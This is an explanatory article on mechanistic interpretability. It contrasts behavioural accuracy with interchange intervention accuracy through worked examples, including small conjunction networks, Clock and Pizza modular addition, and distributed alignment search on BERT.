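# Behavioural accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy as separate tests of interpretability claims

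## What it means to claim that a network uses a particular algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their answers. Researchers in the field often claim that a network uses a particular algorithm, for instance that it adds two numbers by turning them into angles. Two measurements help test such a claim. Behavioural accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network, running normally, gives the correct answer. To measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), researchers copy part of the network's internal state from one input to another. IIA is the share of these experiments in which the network then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The two measurements can differ because they test different parts of the claim.

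### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A neural network represents its input as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, using weights learned in training and a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. The final layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the network chooses the answer with the highest score.

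Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, we already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network. But a long list of multiplications doesn't help a person understand why the network answers as it does. An algorithm describes the same process more coarsely, in terms that a person can follow.

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers write the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables. Each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, a rule that sets its value based on the values of other variables. Input variables are those that depend on no others in the model, output variables are those that no others depend on, and the rest are intermediate variables.

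In a task called hierarchical equality, the input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the answer is the truth value of (w = x) = (y = z), which is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. In the version that Geiger and colleagues use, each object is a triangle, a square or a pentagon, so there are 81 possible inputs. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, whether w = x and whether y = z, and then compares them.

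Other procedures give the same 81 answers. One could first check whether w = x, then check whether y and z are the same if w and x match, or whether they are different if w and x don't match. That procedure has a single intermediate variable, while a lookup table with 81 rows has none.

These procedures differ in how they respond to interventions. Intervening on a variable means fixing it at a chosen value, overriding the mechanism that normally sets it, and recomputing everything downstream. Given the input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the two-check algorithm outputs False because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. If we set the first check to False, the output becomes True, although the input hasn't changed. We can't do the same to the lookup table because it has no variable for whether the first pair matches.

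### Same answers, same steps

To claim that a network uses the two-check algorithm is therefore to claim that it computes the same function as the algorithm and does so in the same way, with something inside it that computes whether w = x and something that computes whether y = z. Checking the network's answers tests only whether the function is the same, so a perfect score on all 81 inputs is compatible with any of the three procedures.

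Cognitive scientists faced this problem with people. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn calls a theory "weakly equivalent" to a person if it accounts only for the inputs and outputs, and "strongly equivalent" if it also gives the algorithm that produces them. His 1984 book *Computation and Cognition* is largely about what a strongly equivalent theory requires. The philosopher Buller gives a stricter definition in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent, every intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the transitions between states also correspond.

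Buller takes an example from another philosopher, Flanagan. A computer receives n and returns (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n, so the numbers 1 to 5 come back unchanged and 6 comes back as 126. A rival program ends with + (2n − n) instead of + n. The two programs give the same output for every input, and Flanagan was willing to accept both as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about the states the machine passes through, so one of them can be false even though both predict every output correctly. Evidence about the intermediate states can therefore settle which program the machine runs when input-output tests can't.

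Evidence about which algorithm a person uses is indirect. Pylyshyn describes a 1966 experiment by Sternberg in which people memorised a short list of items, then judged whether a given item was on it. Each extra item on the list added the same amount to the response time whether the answer was yes or no. If people had stopped searching when they found the target, each extra item would have added only about half as much time when the target was present as when it was absent. The result therefore suggests that they scanned the whole list every time. Researchers can study neural networks much more directly, since they can read and overwrite every activation.

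### A disputed example: modular addition

Modular addition is the standard example of trained networks reaching the same answers by different algorithms. It is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 makes 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) reports two algorithms in small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained to add modulo 59.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both begin by placing each number at a point on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles and reads off the number at the resulting angle. This requires the network to multiply the coordinates of its two inputs, which a transformer's attention mechanism makes possible. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to determine which line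 the midpoint is nearest to. This is the same as finding which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint falls in, hence the algorithm's name. This step requires absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily.

The Pizza algorithm is weak when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre, whatever their sum. On a twelve-hour face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Let θ be 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The Clock algorithm gives a candidate answer c the score cos(θ(a + b − c)). The Pizza algorithm multiplies that score by |cos(θ(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as the two points approach opposite sides.

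Zhong and colleagues looked for this extra factor. The score of the correct answer clearly depended on a − b in a transformer whose attention they had held constant, but not in a standard transformer. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Later work disputes what this means. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the trained networks of Zhong and colleagues and examined whole groups of first-layer neurons together. They found the same disc of added vectors in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network, and concluded that the Clock circuit, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice". McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering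 a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued that both circuits implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. They compare this to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether the programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue. Researchers still use the original measurement, *distance irrelevance*, which scores how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues report 0.85 for their Clock network and 0.17 for their Pizza network, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives values between 0.976 and 0.990 for its own networks, far from the Pizza range.

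Zhong and colleagues' two networks produce measurably different scores, and the disagreement is over whether they use different algorithms. The answer depends partly on how detailed a description the word "algorithm" implies. A researcher who writes the hypothesis as a causal model must at least choose a level of detail, because the claim covers only the intermediate variables that the model names.

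### Why reading a variable is not enough

If someone suspects that a network computes "w = x" on its way to an answer, a natural first step is to train a probe, a separate model that predicts the variable from the activations of some layer. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information, but the rest of the network may not use it. For example, a neuron could be 1 whenever w = x and 0 otherwise, but have outgoing weights that are all zero. A probe could predict "w = x" perfectly from this neuron, even though setting the neuron to any other value would not change any of the network's answers. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make this argument formally in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using a network in which a probe finds information that by construction plays no causal role.

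To test whether a network uses a variable, a researcher changes the variable and observes the output. The 2021 paper illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, carries the partial sum in the activations at some location L, and then adds the third. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations at L, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) while replacing the activations at L with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L holds a copy of the partial sum that nothing downstream uses, the answer will stay at 6. An answer of 15 would suggest that L carries the total of all three numbers.

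This operation is called an interchange intervention. The input the network is processing, here (1, 2, 3), is the base input, and the input that supplies the copied activations is the source input. One swap with the predicted result is weak evidence, because the hypothesis predicts a result for every pair of base and source inputs.

### Alignment and causal abstraction

The experiment needs an alignment, which is a guess about which site in the network, such as a set of neurons or a subspace of a layer, corresponds to each variable of the high-level model (the hypothesised algorithm). Geiger and colleagues (2025) give a small example, a network for hierarchical equality whose weights they chose by hand. Four neurons in its first hidden layer correspond to "w = x", the other four to "y = z", and the two output neurons to the final answer. The alignment leaves out the second hidden layer, which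 doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

Given an alignment, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network's sites always has the same effect as the matching intervention on the high-level variables. For the handmade network, one can check every case: 81 plain inputs, 81² combinations of a base with one source, and 81³ combinations of a base with two sources. The relation holds in every case because the network's designers chose the weights to make it hold. They note that if a network of the same shape has learned the task by training, looking at its weights does not reveal whether it implements the algorithm.

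This is stricter than Buller's strong equivalence, because the correspondence between states has to hold under intervention as well as in normal running. The exact form also allows no exceptions, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures how closely the correspondence holds.

Causal abstraction lets a high-level model omit details of the network. A fully connected network, for example, can have a causal abstraction with only a few connections. At the extreme, a model with only an input variable and an output variable is a causal abstraction of any network that gives the right answers. Purely behavioural tests correspond to this limiting case. Adding an intermediate variable to the model means making a further claim about the network, which could be false.

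The theory comes from research on when a coarse causal model faithfully simplifies a detailed one. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns and human brains as well as to AI. For neural networks, Geiger and colleagues adopted the version that Beckers and Halpern published in 2019. Geiger, Richardson and Potts used an early form of the method in 2020, according to the Stanford AI Lab, on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues described the method in general terms and tried it on a harder version of that task, with sentences full of quantifiers and negations. A network based on the language model BERT, which got 88% of the test right, partly realised the structure of the logical algorithm behind the data. A simpler network that got 46% right showed no such structure.

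### What depends on the difference

People want claims about mechanism largely because they want to know what a system will do with untested inputs. If only the tested inputs mattered, it would be enough for the system to give the right answers on them.

Pylyshyn gives an example of how little a record of behaviour can reveal about the algorithm behind it. A box emits electrical pulses, and a double pulse always comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". Anyone could write a program that reproduces this record exactly, but the program would start to fail if the box sent German words, because the regularity would disappear.

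Similarly, the Stanford AI Lab argues that input-output tests become a poor guide to an AI system's behaviour once it receives inputs unlike those tested. If a high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, people can assess the network's robustness or fairness by reasoning about that model. Their conclusions are still extrapolations, because researchers can try the swaps on only a sample of a large network's inputs, and nothing guarantees that the network follows the same procedure on other inputs. But knowing the mechanism gives them a reason to expect the network to succeed on some inputs and fail on others.

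Results from the modular addition networks match such an expectation. The Pizza algorithm should fail on pairs of points that lie opposite each other on a circle. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their constant-attention network to one circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its accuracy at particular values of a − b fell to zero. With three circles, which fail on different pairs, overall accuracy was 91.4%.

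## How the two accuracies are computed

Behavioural accuracy requires running the network once on each input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) uses pairs of inputs. For each pair, the researcher runs both the network and the high-level model, in each case copying part of the run on one input into the run on the other. The formula for IIA includes behavioural accuracy as a special case, which determines how much we can infer about one score from the other.

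### Behavioural accuracy

Let N(x) be the network's answer to input x, and M(x) the high-level model's answer. For a task with n possible inputs,

behavioural accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1{N(x) = M(x)}

The sum runs over all n inputs, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition, which gives the percentage of inputs on which the network agrees with the high-level model. If the high-level model solves the task, this is the ordinary accuracy that machine-learning papers usually report. The calculation does not use the high-level model's intermediate variables.

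### Interchange intervention accuracy

The same 2022 paper contains a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes "p and q", with inputs of 1 for True and 0 for False, and it has two hidden neurons:

H1 = 0.45p + 0.05q

H2 = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network answers True if H1 + H2 − 1 is above 0. The high-level model also has two intermediate variables, V1, which copies p, and V2, which copies q. It outputs True if V1 and V2 are both True. The alignment pairs V1 with H1 and V2 with H2.

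Suppose we want to test V1 with a base input in which only q is True and a source input in which only p is True. The experiment has five steps.

1. Run the network on the source and store the state at the site. Here H1 is 0.45.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the site with the stored value before the computation goes on. H1 would have been 0.05 and is now 0.45. H2 keeps its base value of 0.5.
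3. Read off the network's answer. The score is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the answer is False.
4. Do the same in the high-level model. V1 is True on the source and V2 is True on the base, so the model's answer is True.
5. Compare the two answers. They differ, so this swap is a failure.

IIA is the share of swaps that succeed. Write N(b ← s) for the network's answer on base b when the site takes its value from source s, and M(b ← s) for the high-level model's answer when the matching variable takes its value from s. For one variable,

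IIA = (1/n²) × Σ 1{N(b ← s) = M(b ← s)}

The sum runs over all n² ordered pairs of inputs, including the n pairs in which b and s are the same input. The order matters because copying from s into b is a different experiment from copying from b into s.

When the high-level model has several intermediate variables, the 2022 formula tests them one at a time. Geiger and colleagues first remove the other variables and connect their inputs directly to whatever depended on them. In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the model for testing "w = x" has only that intermediate variable and computes whether y = z directly from the base input. The network can then compute "y = z" anywhere and in any way without lowering the score, so a high IIA for one variable is no evidence about the others.

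Testing every pair takes much more compute as the number of inputs grows. The 81 inputs of hierarchical equality give 6,561 swaps per variable, which a computer can run in moments, but the 10,000 test examples of one language task in the 2022 paper would give 100 million. Researchers usually draw pairs at random instead, so the published figure is an estimate. If the true IIA is about 81%, an estimate from 1,000 random pairs has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points.

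The pairs need not have equal weight. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define IIA as an average over whatever distribution of interventions the researcher chooses. The 2022 formula is the case where every ordered pair has the same weight. Two teams could therefore correctly report different IIA figures for the same network and alignment if they chose different distributions.

They also describe IIA as one of a family of measures that compare a network with a simpler model. IIA checks whether the final answers match exactly and averages the results. A swap that takes the network from near certainty to a slight preference for the same answer therefore counts as no change, while a tiny shift counts as a complete change if it alters the answer. Other researchers compare probabilities or logits, which are sensitive to changes in confidence. In 2019, Beckers and colleagues proposed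 taking the largest discrepancy over all interventions, so that the single worst swap would determine the score.

### The 32 swaps in the conjunction network

Run normally, the small network gives the right answer on all four inputs, so its behavioural accuracy is 100%.

| p, q | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
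| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and testing two variables on each pair gives 32 swaps. The high-level model predicts True in the eight swaps where the input that supplies V1 has p True and the input that supplies V2 has q True. The network outputs False in six of those eight.

| Neuron swapped | Base (p, q) | Source (p, q) | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 − 1 |
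|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | False, True | True, True | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| H1 | True, True | True, False | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| H1 | False, True | True, False | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| H2 | True, True | False, True | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| H2 | True, False | True, True | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| H2 | True, False | False, True | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

In the 24 swaps where the prediction is False, the score never rises above −0.40 and the network correctly answers False. That makes 26 successes out of 32, or 81.25%, the figure Geiger and colleagues report.

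The two small weights cause the failures. Each neuron mainly follows one input but picks up 0.05 from the other. When p and q are both True in a normal run, the large weights contribute 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, which is short of the threshold of 1, and the small weights bring the total to 1.05. A swap between different inputs loses at least one of the small contributions, so the total is 1.00 or 0.95. The network therefore gets "True and True" right only because each neuron carries a little information about the variable it isn't supposed to represent, and nothing in the high-level model corresponds to that information.

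The network never answers True after a swap that mixes two different inputs, even though its IIA of 81.25% suggests a fairly good match. Its only two correct True answers come from swaps where both base and source are "True, True", so the copied value replaces an identical one. The 2022 paper argues that the higher the IIA, the more justified we are in reasoning about the high-level model in place of the network, but anyone who used the high-level model here to predict when a mixed state produces True would be wrong every time.

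The count of six also overstates the variety of the failures, because there are only three faulty states and each appears twice in the table. The network has only two hidden neurons, so copying H1 from s into b gives the same pair of values as copying H2 from b into s.

Four of the six failures have a score of exactly 0 and fail only because the rule requires a score above 0 for True. If a score of 0 also counted as True, the same weights would give 30 successes out of 32, or 93.75%. Behavioural accuracy would be 100% under either rule, since none of the four inputs scores exactly 0 in a normal run. Exact ties are unlikely in a large trained network, but swaps can leave many scores so close to the threshold that small numerical differences determine the outcome.

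The IIA also depends on how researchers combine results across variables. H1 and H2 each fail on three of their 16 pairs, so the IIA is 81.25% for each variable separately and for the two pooled. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) counts a pair of inputs as a success only if the swap matches for every variable in the high-level model. The six failures fall on six different ordered pairs, so by this count the conjunction network succeeds on 10 of 16 pairs, or 62.5%. The paper also examines which inputs can exchange states in both directions without any mismatch. In the conjunction network, "False, False" can do so with each of the other three inputs, but no two of those three can do so with each other.

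### Same answers, different IIA

Changing the threshold shows how weakly the network's behaviour constrains its IIA. Keep the four weights as they are and let the network answer True when H1 + H2 is above some number t, which was 1 in the original. The network answers all four inputs correctly for any t from 0.55 up to, but not including, 1.05. Within that range the IIA takes three different values:

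| Threshold t | Behavioural accuracy | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to just under 0.60 | 100% | 93.75% |
| 0.60 to just under 0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 to just under 1.00 | 100% | 93.75% |
| 1.00 to just under 1.05 | 100% | 81.25% |

At the low end of the range, the network instead outputs True for some states where V1 is False. With t at 0.57, for instance, this happens when H1 is 0.05 and H2 is 0.55.

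Geiger and colleagues repaired the original network with a single training step aimed at the correct answer after a swap. The new weights are

H1 = 0.5012p + 0.05q

H2 = 0.05p + 0.5512q

and the network now answers True if 1.0231 × H1 + 1.0256 × H2 − 0.9488 is above 0. The state that used to fall furthest short takes H1 from an input where only p is True and H2 from an input where only q is True. Its values are now 0.5012 and 0.5512, and its score is about 0.13. Among the swaps that should give False, the highest score is about −0.28. All 32 swaps therefore match and the IIA is 100%, while the network's four normal answers are the same as before.

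The small weights are still 0.05. H1 is 0.5512 when both inputs are True and 0.5012 when only p is, so it still carries some information about q. That difference no longer changes any answer. A site can therefore have perfect IIA and still carry information beyond its variable, as long as the extra information doesn't change the output in any of the swaps.

### What one score implies about the other

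If the base and the source are the same input, the stored state is the one the site would have had anyway, so overwriting the site with it changes nothing. In symbols, N(b ← b) = N(b) and M(b ← b) = M(b). Behavioural accuracy is therefore the IIA over same-input pairs alone, as Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction*. These equalities hold for any site and any alignment, so if a same-input swap changes the network's answer, the code has a bug.

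It may help to picture the pairs as a square grid, with a row for each base and a column for each source. Behavioural accuracy is the average along the diagonal, and IIA is the average over the whole grid. The consequences that follow are arithmetic from the two formulas and not published results. The diagonal has n of the n² cells, a share of 1/n, so

IIA = (1/n) × behavioural accuracy + (1 − 1/n) × IIA on pairs of different inputs

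For the conjunction network, n is 4 and behavioural accuracy is 100%. For each variable, 9 of the 12 pairs of different inputs (75%) succeed. The formula gives 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 75% = 81.25%, as expected.

If IIA is 100% over all pairs, every cell in the grid is a success, including those on the diagonal, so the network must have perfect behavioural accuracy. The converse is false, and the conjunction network is a counterexample. In general, perfect behavioural accuracy guarantees only an IIA of at least 1/n, which is close to zero when n is large.

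A high IIA short of 100% guarantees almost as little about behaviour. At worst, all the failures lie on the diagonal, so the most we can conclude is that

behavioural accuracy ≥ 1 − n × (1 − IIA)

With the 81 inputs of the hierarchical equality task, an IIA of 99% guarantees only that behavioural accuracy is at least 19%. With 1,000 inputs, behavioural accuracy could be 0% at an IIA of 99.9%, because the 0.1% of pairs that fail could be the 1,000 same-input pairs.

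A network at this limit could be built. The site holds a full copy of the input, and the rest of the layer holds another. The later layers compare the two copies. If they differ, the network works out what the high-level model would answer after that swap and gives that answer. If they are the same, it gives a wrong answer. The network is wrong on every normal run and right on every swap between different inputs, so its behavioural accuracy is 0 and its IIA is 1 − 1/n. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a network, but the example shows that a high IIA does not mathematically imply competence at the task. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two scores correlate in trained networks.

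A perfect IIA score is weaker evidence of perfect behavioural accuracy when it comes from a sample of input pairs. If a researcher draws 1,000 random pairs from a task with 1,000 inputs, the expected number of same-input pairs is one, and there is a 37% chance of drawing none. The model could then score perfectly on the sample and still fail every normal run. For a task with n inputs, measuring behavioural accuracy directly takes only n runs, far fewer than the n² swaps of a full IIA test, so there is little reason to infer it.

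### What a perfect score proves

If every pair succeeds for a variable V, and V affects the answer, then the site must at least distinguish the values of V. If two sources gave V different values but left the site in the same state, the network would give the same answer whichever source supplied the state. The high-level model would give different answers for some base, so at least one of the two swaps would fail.

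A perfect score also shows that, for every base, the rest of the network responds to that state as the high-level model predicts. A probe can't show this, since it can also read a variable from a neuron that nothing downstream uses. Such a neuron would fail every swap where the network answers the base correctly and the high-level model predicts that the swap will change the answer.

This evidence is limited, however, because an interchange intervention only gives a site values that some input produces. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, distinguish two relations between a network and a high-level model. Constructive abstraction requires the two to agree for any values imposed on the sites. Interchange abstraction is the same relation restricted to values that arise from running the network on inputs, so it is weaker.

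Their example of constructive abstraction, taken from Beckers and Halpern, is a vote on a petition. The detailed model has 99 people who each vote yes or no, partly in response to two advertisements. The simplified model divides them into three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the petition passes, which takes more than 49 votes. Any pattern of votes imposed on the 33 people in a group has a matching intervention on the simplified model, which sets the group's total to the number of yes votes in the pattern.

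A neuron can be set to values that no input produces. In the repaired conjunction network, H1 stays at or below 0.5512 on every input. If we run the network on "False, False" and force H1 to be 1, the score is 1.0231 − 0.9488, or about 0.07, so the network outputs True. According to the high-level model, the output must be False because V2 is False, whatever value of V1 we take H1 = 1 to represent. So the high-level model is not a constructive abstraction of the network in the strict sense, even though the network has an IIA of 100%. Better weights wouldn't help, because as long as the output adds up the two neurons with positive weights, a large enough value of H1 will outweigh any given value of H2.

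It is debatable how much this matters. H1 is never 1 on any of the network's inputs, so that case doesn't affect someone who only wants to predict the network's answers to them. Lorenz and Tull suggest that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only values that the model itself produces, and nobody could test every value of a continuous neuron. But some researchers steer networks by adding a vector to their activations, which can push a site outside its usual range, and we can't infer from a perfect IIA what happens then. Even when each site takes only values that it has in the original network, the combination of values may be new. For example, H1 = 0.45 and H2 = 0.50 both occur in the original network, but never on the same input.

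The literature's terminology can obscure this limit. The 2022 paper calls its condition constructive abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense, although it tests only interchange interventions. Beckers and Halpern require every possible state of a site to correspond to some value of the high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues relax that requirement in *Causal Abstraction* by leaving the correspondence undefined for states that no input produces. When researchers infer from a perfect IIA that an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, it is safest to read the claim in this weaker sense.

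Even interchange abstraction requires more than a perfect score on one variable at a time, because it also covers joint swaps, in which several sites take their values from different sources. In the conjunction network, joint swaps add nothing, since overwriting both neurons only produces pairs of values that the 32 single swaps already produce. In a larger network, a joint swap can combine the states of three or more inputs, which no single swap does.

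IIA also compares only final answers, while the full definition in *Causal Abstraction* requires the intermediate variables to agree too. Suppose an algorithm adds four numbers in sequence, with one variable for the sum of the first two and another for the sum of the first three. If we swap the two-number sum, the site for the three-number sum should change to match. A correct final answer doesn't show that it did, because the swapped value might have reached the output by another route. A researcher has to check this by reading the state at the second site after the swap.

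## Finding the site that carries a variable

An IIA score depends on the alignment as well as on the algorithm. A network that fails many swaps may be using a different algorithm, or it may be using the right one while the researcher swaps the wrong part of the network. Behavioural accuracy doesn't have this ambiguity because computing it doesn't require choosing a site.

### One network in two sets of coordinates

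Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with another small network for "p and q". Its two hidden neurons are

H1 = cos(20°) × p − sin(20°) × q ≈ 0.94p − 0.34q

H2 = sin(20°) × p + cos(20°) × q ≈ 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers True if H1 + H2 − 1.8 is above 0. The score is about 0.08 when p and q are both True and at most −0.52 otherwise, so behavioural accuracy is 100%.

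In the high-level model, V1 copies p and V2 copies q. Suppose we pair V1 with H1 and V2 with H2, then copy the value of H1 from a run on "True, True" into a run on "False, True". The high-level model predicts True. In the network, H1 becomes 0.60 and H2 stays at 0.94, so the score is −0.26 and the network outputs False. Only one other swap among the 32 fails, with the same values of H1 and H2. The IIA is therefore 93.75%, so the high-level model is not an exact causal abstraction of the network under this alignment.

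Yet the hypothesis is fine. If we plot p and q as a point on a plane, the hidden layer is that point turned by 20 degrees around the origin. We can turn it back:

Y1 = cos(20°) × H1 + sin(20°) × H2 = p

Y2 = −sin(20°) × H1 + cos(20°) × H2 = q

If we pair V1 with Y1 and V2 with Y2, the swap that failed earlier succeeds. It sets Y1 to 1, and Y2 is already 1. Rotating the pair forward again gives H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28, the network's normal state for "True, True", so the answer is True. All 32 swaps succeed in these coordinates. Geiger and colleagues call the earlier negative conclusion spurious because it came from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

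The example is unusually easy in that Y1 and Y2 are just the two inputs. Every swap therefore recreates a state that some ordinary input produces, so a network with perfect behavioural accuracy is bound to pass. Passing every swap also doesn't identify a unique site in this example. Turning the layer back by any angle from 14 to 23 degrees passes all 32 swaps, because the little mixing that remains never pushes a score across the threshold.

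### Distributed alignment search

Before 2023, researchers usually paired each variable with a group of neurons, which they chose by hand or found by trying many groups. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32, and Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing them all, at about one second each, would take 19 years. Even a full search could miss the variable, because each neuron may mix several variables, as in the 20-degree network.

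Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns the coordinates by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks.

1. Train the network on its task and freeze its weights. Choose a layer to examine and the number of dimensions, k, to give each variable.
2. Take an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the layer's activations without stretching them. Each rotated dimension is a weighted mixture of neurons.
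3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate the layer's activations in both runs. Overwrite the k dimensions for the variable with their source values, leaving the other dimensions at their base values.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the network's output with the high-level model's answer after the matching swap, and adjust R to make that answer more probable. Repeat with many pairs.

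Write h(x) for the layer's activations on input x. With m variables, each taking its value from its own source, the activations after the swap are

h* = R⁻¹ ( P₀ R h(b) + P₁ R h(s₁) + … + Pₘ R h(sₘ) )

Here P₁ keeps the rotated dimensions that belong to the first variable and sets the others to zero, and so on up to Pₘ. P₀ keeps the dimensions that retain their base values. The loss, the quantity that gradient descent reduces, is

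L(R) = −Σ log (probability that the network gives to the high-level model's answer after the swap)

The sum runs over the training pairs, and the loss is the standard cross-entropy when the high-level model gives one definite answer. DAS can't use IIA as the loss because IIA changes only when an answer flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Once R is trained, the researcher computes IIA in the usual way, using h* instead of swapping neurons.

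For a single variable the formula simplifies to

h* = h(b) + W Wᵀ ( h(s) − h(b) )

where the k columns of W are the rotated directions that belong to the variable. The other directions have dropped out, so there is no need to learn them. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, accordingly trains only those k directions.

With DAS, the researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions, although a variant called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of dimensions as well. DAS also fits R to the hypothesis being tested, so a high IIA means that a search found a site that behaves like the variable. This is weaker evidence than the same score at a site named in advance. If the layer is large enough, DAS can raise the IIA of even a random network.

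### Three hypotheses that behaviour cannot separate

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to the hierarchical equality task, (w = x) = (y = z). They represented each object by a random vector and trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples. It reached 100% accuracy in training and on new vectors. They then tested three high-level models:

- One computes both w = x and y = z, then compares the results.
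- One computes only w = x and leaves the rest to the final step.
- One stores the identity of the first object, w, and leaves all the computation to the final step.

Each of these solves the task perfectly, so the network's behavioural accuracy supports them all equally. For each, they trained rotations on 640,000 examples at every layer, with several subspace sizes and two network sizes. The examples for the first model included joint swaps, in which the two variables take their values from different sources. The best IIA in each layer was as follows.

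| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

True and False were equally common in the data, so a score of about 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two models with equality variables fit the first layer almost perfectly, and the model that stores the first object doesn't fit any of the three layers. The second of the two successful models is the first with one variable removed, so they are compatible.

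If the researchers had looked only at layer 3, they would have rejected the correct algorithm. By that layer, the network has probably combined the two comparisons into an answer, so the separate results are no longer there to swap.

The choice of site matters for the unsuccessful model too. If the site were the network's input, replacing the vector for w with the one from another input would be the same as running the network on a different input, which it would answer correctly. So the model that stores w is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, as long as the site is the input. The low scores count against the narrower claim that some rotated part of a later layer still carries w separately.

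Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the site for "w = x" might hold the identities of the two objects, which the network would compare later. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one within the subspace it had found, looking for the identity of w in half of that subspace's dimensions. The IIA was 0.50 to 0.51. They concluded that the network had encoded the relation itself and discarded the objects' identities.

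These scores come from the training pairs, but DAS probably did not reach them by memorising examples. A rotation of 16 neurons has only 120 adjustable parameters and one of 32 has 496, while the training set has 640,000 examples. The bigger limitation is that the three runs for each score repeated only the search for the rotation, on the same trained network.

Alignments that use neurons directly provide a baseline for judging how much the rotation helped. For the model with both equalities, a search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. Geiger and colleagues also converted the learned rotation into the nearest alignment with single neurons, by repeatedly pairing the rotated dimension and the neuron with the strongest remaining connection. This alignment scored 0.73. Neither figure establishes the best score possible with neurons, because the search tried only sliding windows of neurons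 adjacent in the list, and the conversion started from a rotation trained for another purpose.

### A perfect score for a variable that came apart

Their other experiment used the language model BERT and a set of sentence pairs called MoNLI. The sentences in each pair are identical except that one uses a more general word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail the same sentence with "instruments", because they may be playing other instruments. After fine-tuning, BERT judged every training and test pair correctly.

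The high-level model has two intermediate variables. One is whether the sentences contain a negation, and the other is lexical entailment, meaning whether the first word entails the second. The output is the value of lexical entailment, reversed if there is a negation. The researchers searched the activations of a marker at the start of the input, which BERT uses to make its final prediction. In layer 9 of 12, an alignment with 256 dimensions for each variable reached an IIA of 100%. A simpler high-level model with only the lexical entailment variable also reached 100% in that layer.

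They then repeated the test for hidden contents on the lexical entailment subspace, where a second rotation found the identity of a single word with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace was, in their words, a "data structure" holding two words, rather than the representation of the relation it had appeared to be.

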